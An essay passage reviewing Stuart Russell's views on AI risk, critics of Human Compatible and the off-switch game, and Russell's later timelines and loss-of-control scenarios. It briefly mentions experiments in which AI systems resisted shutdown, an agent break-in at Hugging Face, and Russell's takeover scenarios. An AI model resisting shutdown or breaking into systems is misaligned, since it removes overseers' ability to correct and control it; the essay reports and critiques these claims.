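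This is a better standard than Alexander's, and Russell doesn't clearly fail it. Alexander himself wondered whether Russell was describing how the faults of ordinary AI had led him to worry. A reader who had talked with Russell thought this was mostly right.

### Too ordinary, too hopeful

Alexander called Russell's *Human Compatible* "a bizarrely normal, respectable book". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had asked what would happen if a machine put everyone in frozen storage because that didn't count as killing them, whereas Alexander could imagine his mother reading Russell's book without alarm. He meant this mostly as praise, but a reader who agrees with Russell because Facebook already causes trouble may not understand why a much more capable machine could escape control.

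Some effective altruists made that criticism directly. One complained that the book explains the core of the problem in only a couple of pages and doesn't connect it well to how engineers train neural networks. The complaint about neural networks looks stronger now than it did in 2019, because today's language models fit the standard model only loosely.

The same critic thought Russell's solution was far less promising than Russell made it sound. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) summarizes Russell as claiming that uncertainty about human preferences "will keep AI systems safe". The critics of the off-switch game showed that uncertainty does this only under conditions that a real machine may not meet.

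Alexander found the research inspiring but noticed a gap in it. Russell had advised against ruling out any possible preference in advance, but a robot that considers them all can't generalize. It might learn only that Harriet values a paperclip at 80 cents at 12:08 a.m. on January 14th while standing in her bedroom. Russell wrote that current thinking about machine learning included the general idea of a solution, which Alexander found half meaningless and half reassuring.

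Russell sounded less hopeful when he spoke to Pinker. He called it "a big ask" to guarantee that people would keep power over AI forever, and said that researchers would have to solve many very difficult problems before his plan had a chance of working. The critics were right that the book could leave readers too confident, but Russell didn't think the problem was close to being solved.

### Second thoughts

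Aaronson later worked on AI safety, a problem he had ranked below others. In 2022 he took leave from his university and spent two years studying it at OpenAI, where he designed a hidden statistical watermark for chatbot text. Yet his 2023 essay "Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?" moved closer to Pinker on one point. He accepted that great intelligence can serve a worthless goal, but thought it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from decent goals. In his review, he had argued that the two separate easily, citing the foolish things clever men do for sex.

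Turner also had second thoughts. In his 2022 post "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", he argued that rewards shape a trained system's habits without necessarily becoming its goal. LeCun had made a similar point to Russell on Facebook in 2019.

Russell moved in the other direction. In March 2023 he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In 2019 he had quoted Alexander's joke about believers and skeptics who want the same thing, but it no longer described him.

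By September 2026 he was also proposing something closer to a rule. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared merely slowing AI down to driving toward a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that developers could pass only by showing that a system was safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. This is more practical than a limit on research, because a regulator can see when a product goes on sale. But it wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since most of the agents involved were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

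Russell also withdrew his concession about timing. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he doubted that chatbots would lead to artificial general intelligence and thought they might have plateaued because companies had used up the world's high-quality text. About a year later, Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reported that he put artificial general intelligence one to four years away and was impressed that an OpenAI system had solved some 400 important mathematical problems within days.

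Russell's new date isn't strictly comparable with what he told Pinker in 2020, which was about superintelligence. Still, someone who expects machines as versatile as people by about 2030 can't easily say that superintelligence isn't a pressing concern. Russell had good reason to change his mind, but he had misjudged language models at least twice by then, so his new estimate also warrants caution.

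Russell's trust in early warnings has also weakened. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Nils Gilman writes that Russell told him in mid-2026 about the head of an AI company, whom Russell wouldn't name. This executive thought governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considered that the best case. Russell's examples of such a disaster included a cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid or froze its banks for weeks.

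More encouragingly, Gilman also reports that the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, three days after its release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The government acted before any catastrophe had happened, but it lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. The episode shows that officials can act on a warning, but it is little evidence of whether they would keep strong limits in place.

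Russell no longer sounds optimistic. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he described a slow loss of control in which people hand more and more work to machines and lose the ability to do it themselves. This scenario is harder for Pinker to dismiss than the paperclip machine because it requires only that people keep choosing what is convenient, not that a machine have a stupid goal or a wish to survive. However, it is also less obviously a path to extinction.

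His account of a fast loss of control is much weaker. He said that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct" and value their own existence above that of people. In 2019 he had told LeCun that his argument needed no such instinct, and the shutdown experiments don't establish one, since clear instructions usually removed the resistance. He also suggested that machines might divert the sun's radiation for a few days, turning the Earth into a frozen ball of nitrogen and oxygen and killing everyone in about 72 hours. The air would take far longer than that to freeze, and this is a clear example of the exotic scenarios Pinker had complained about.
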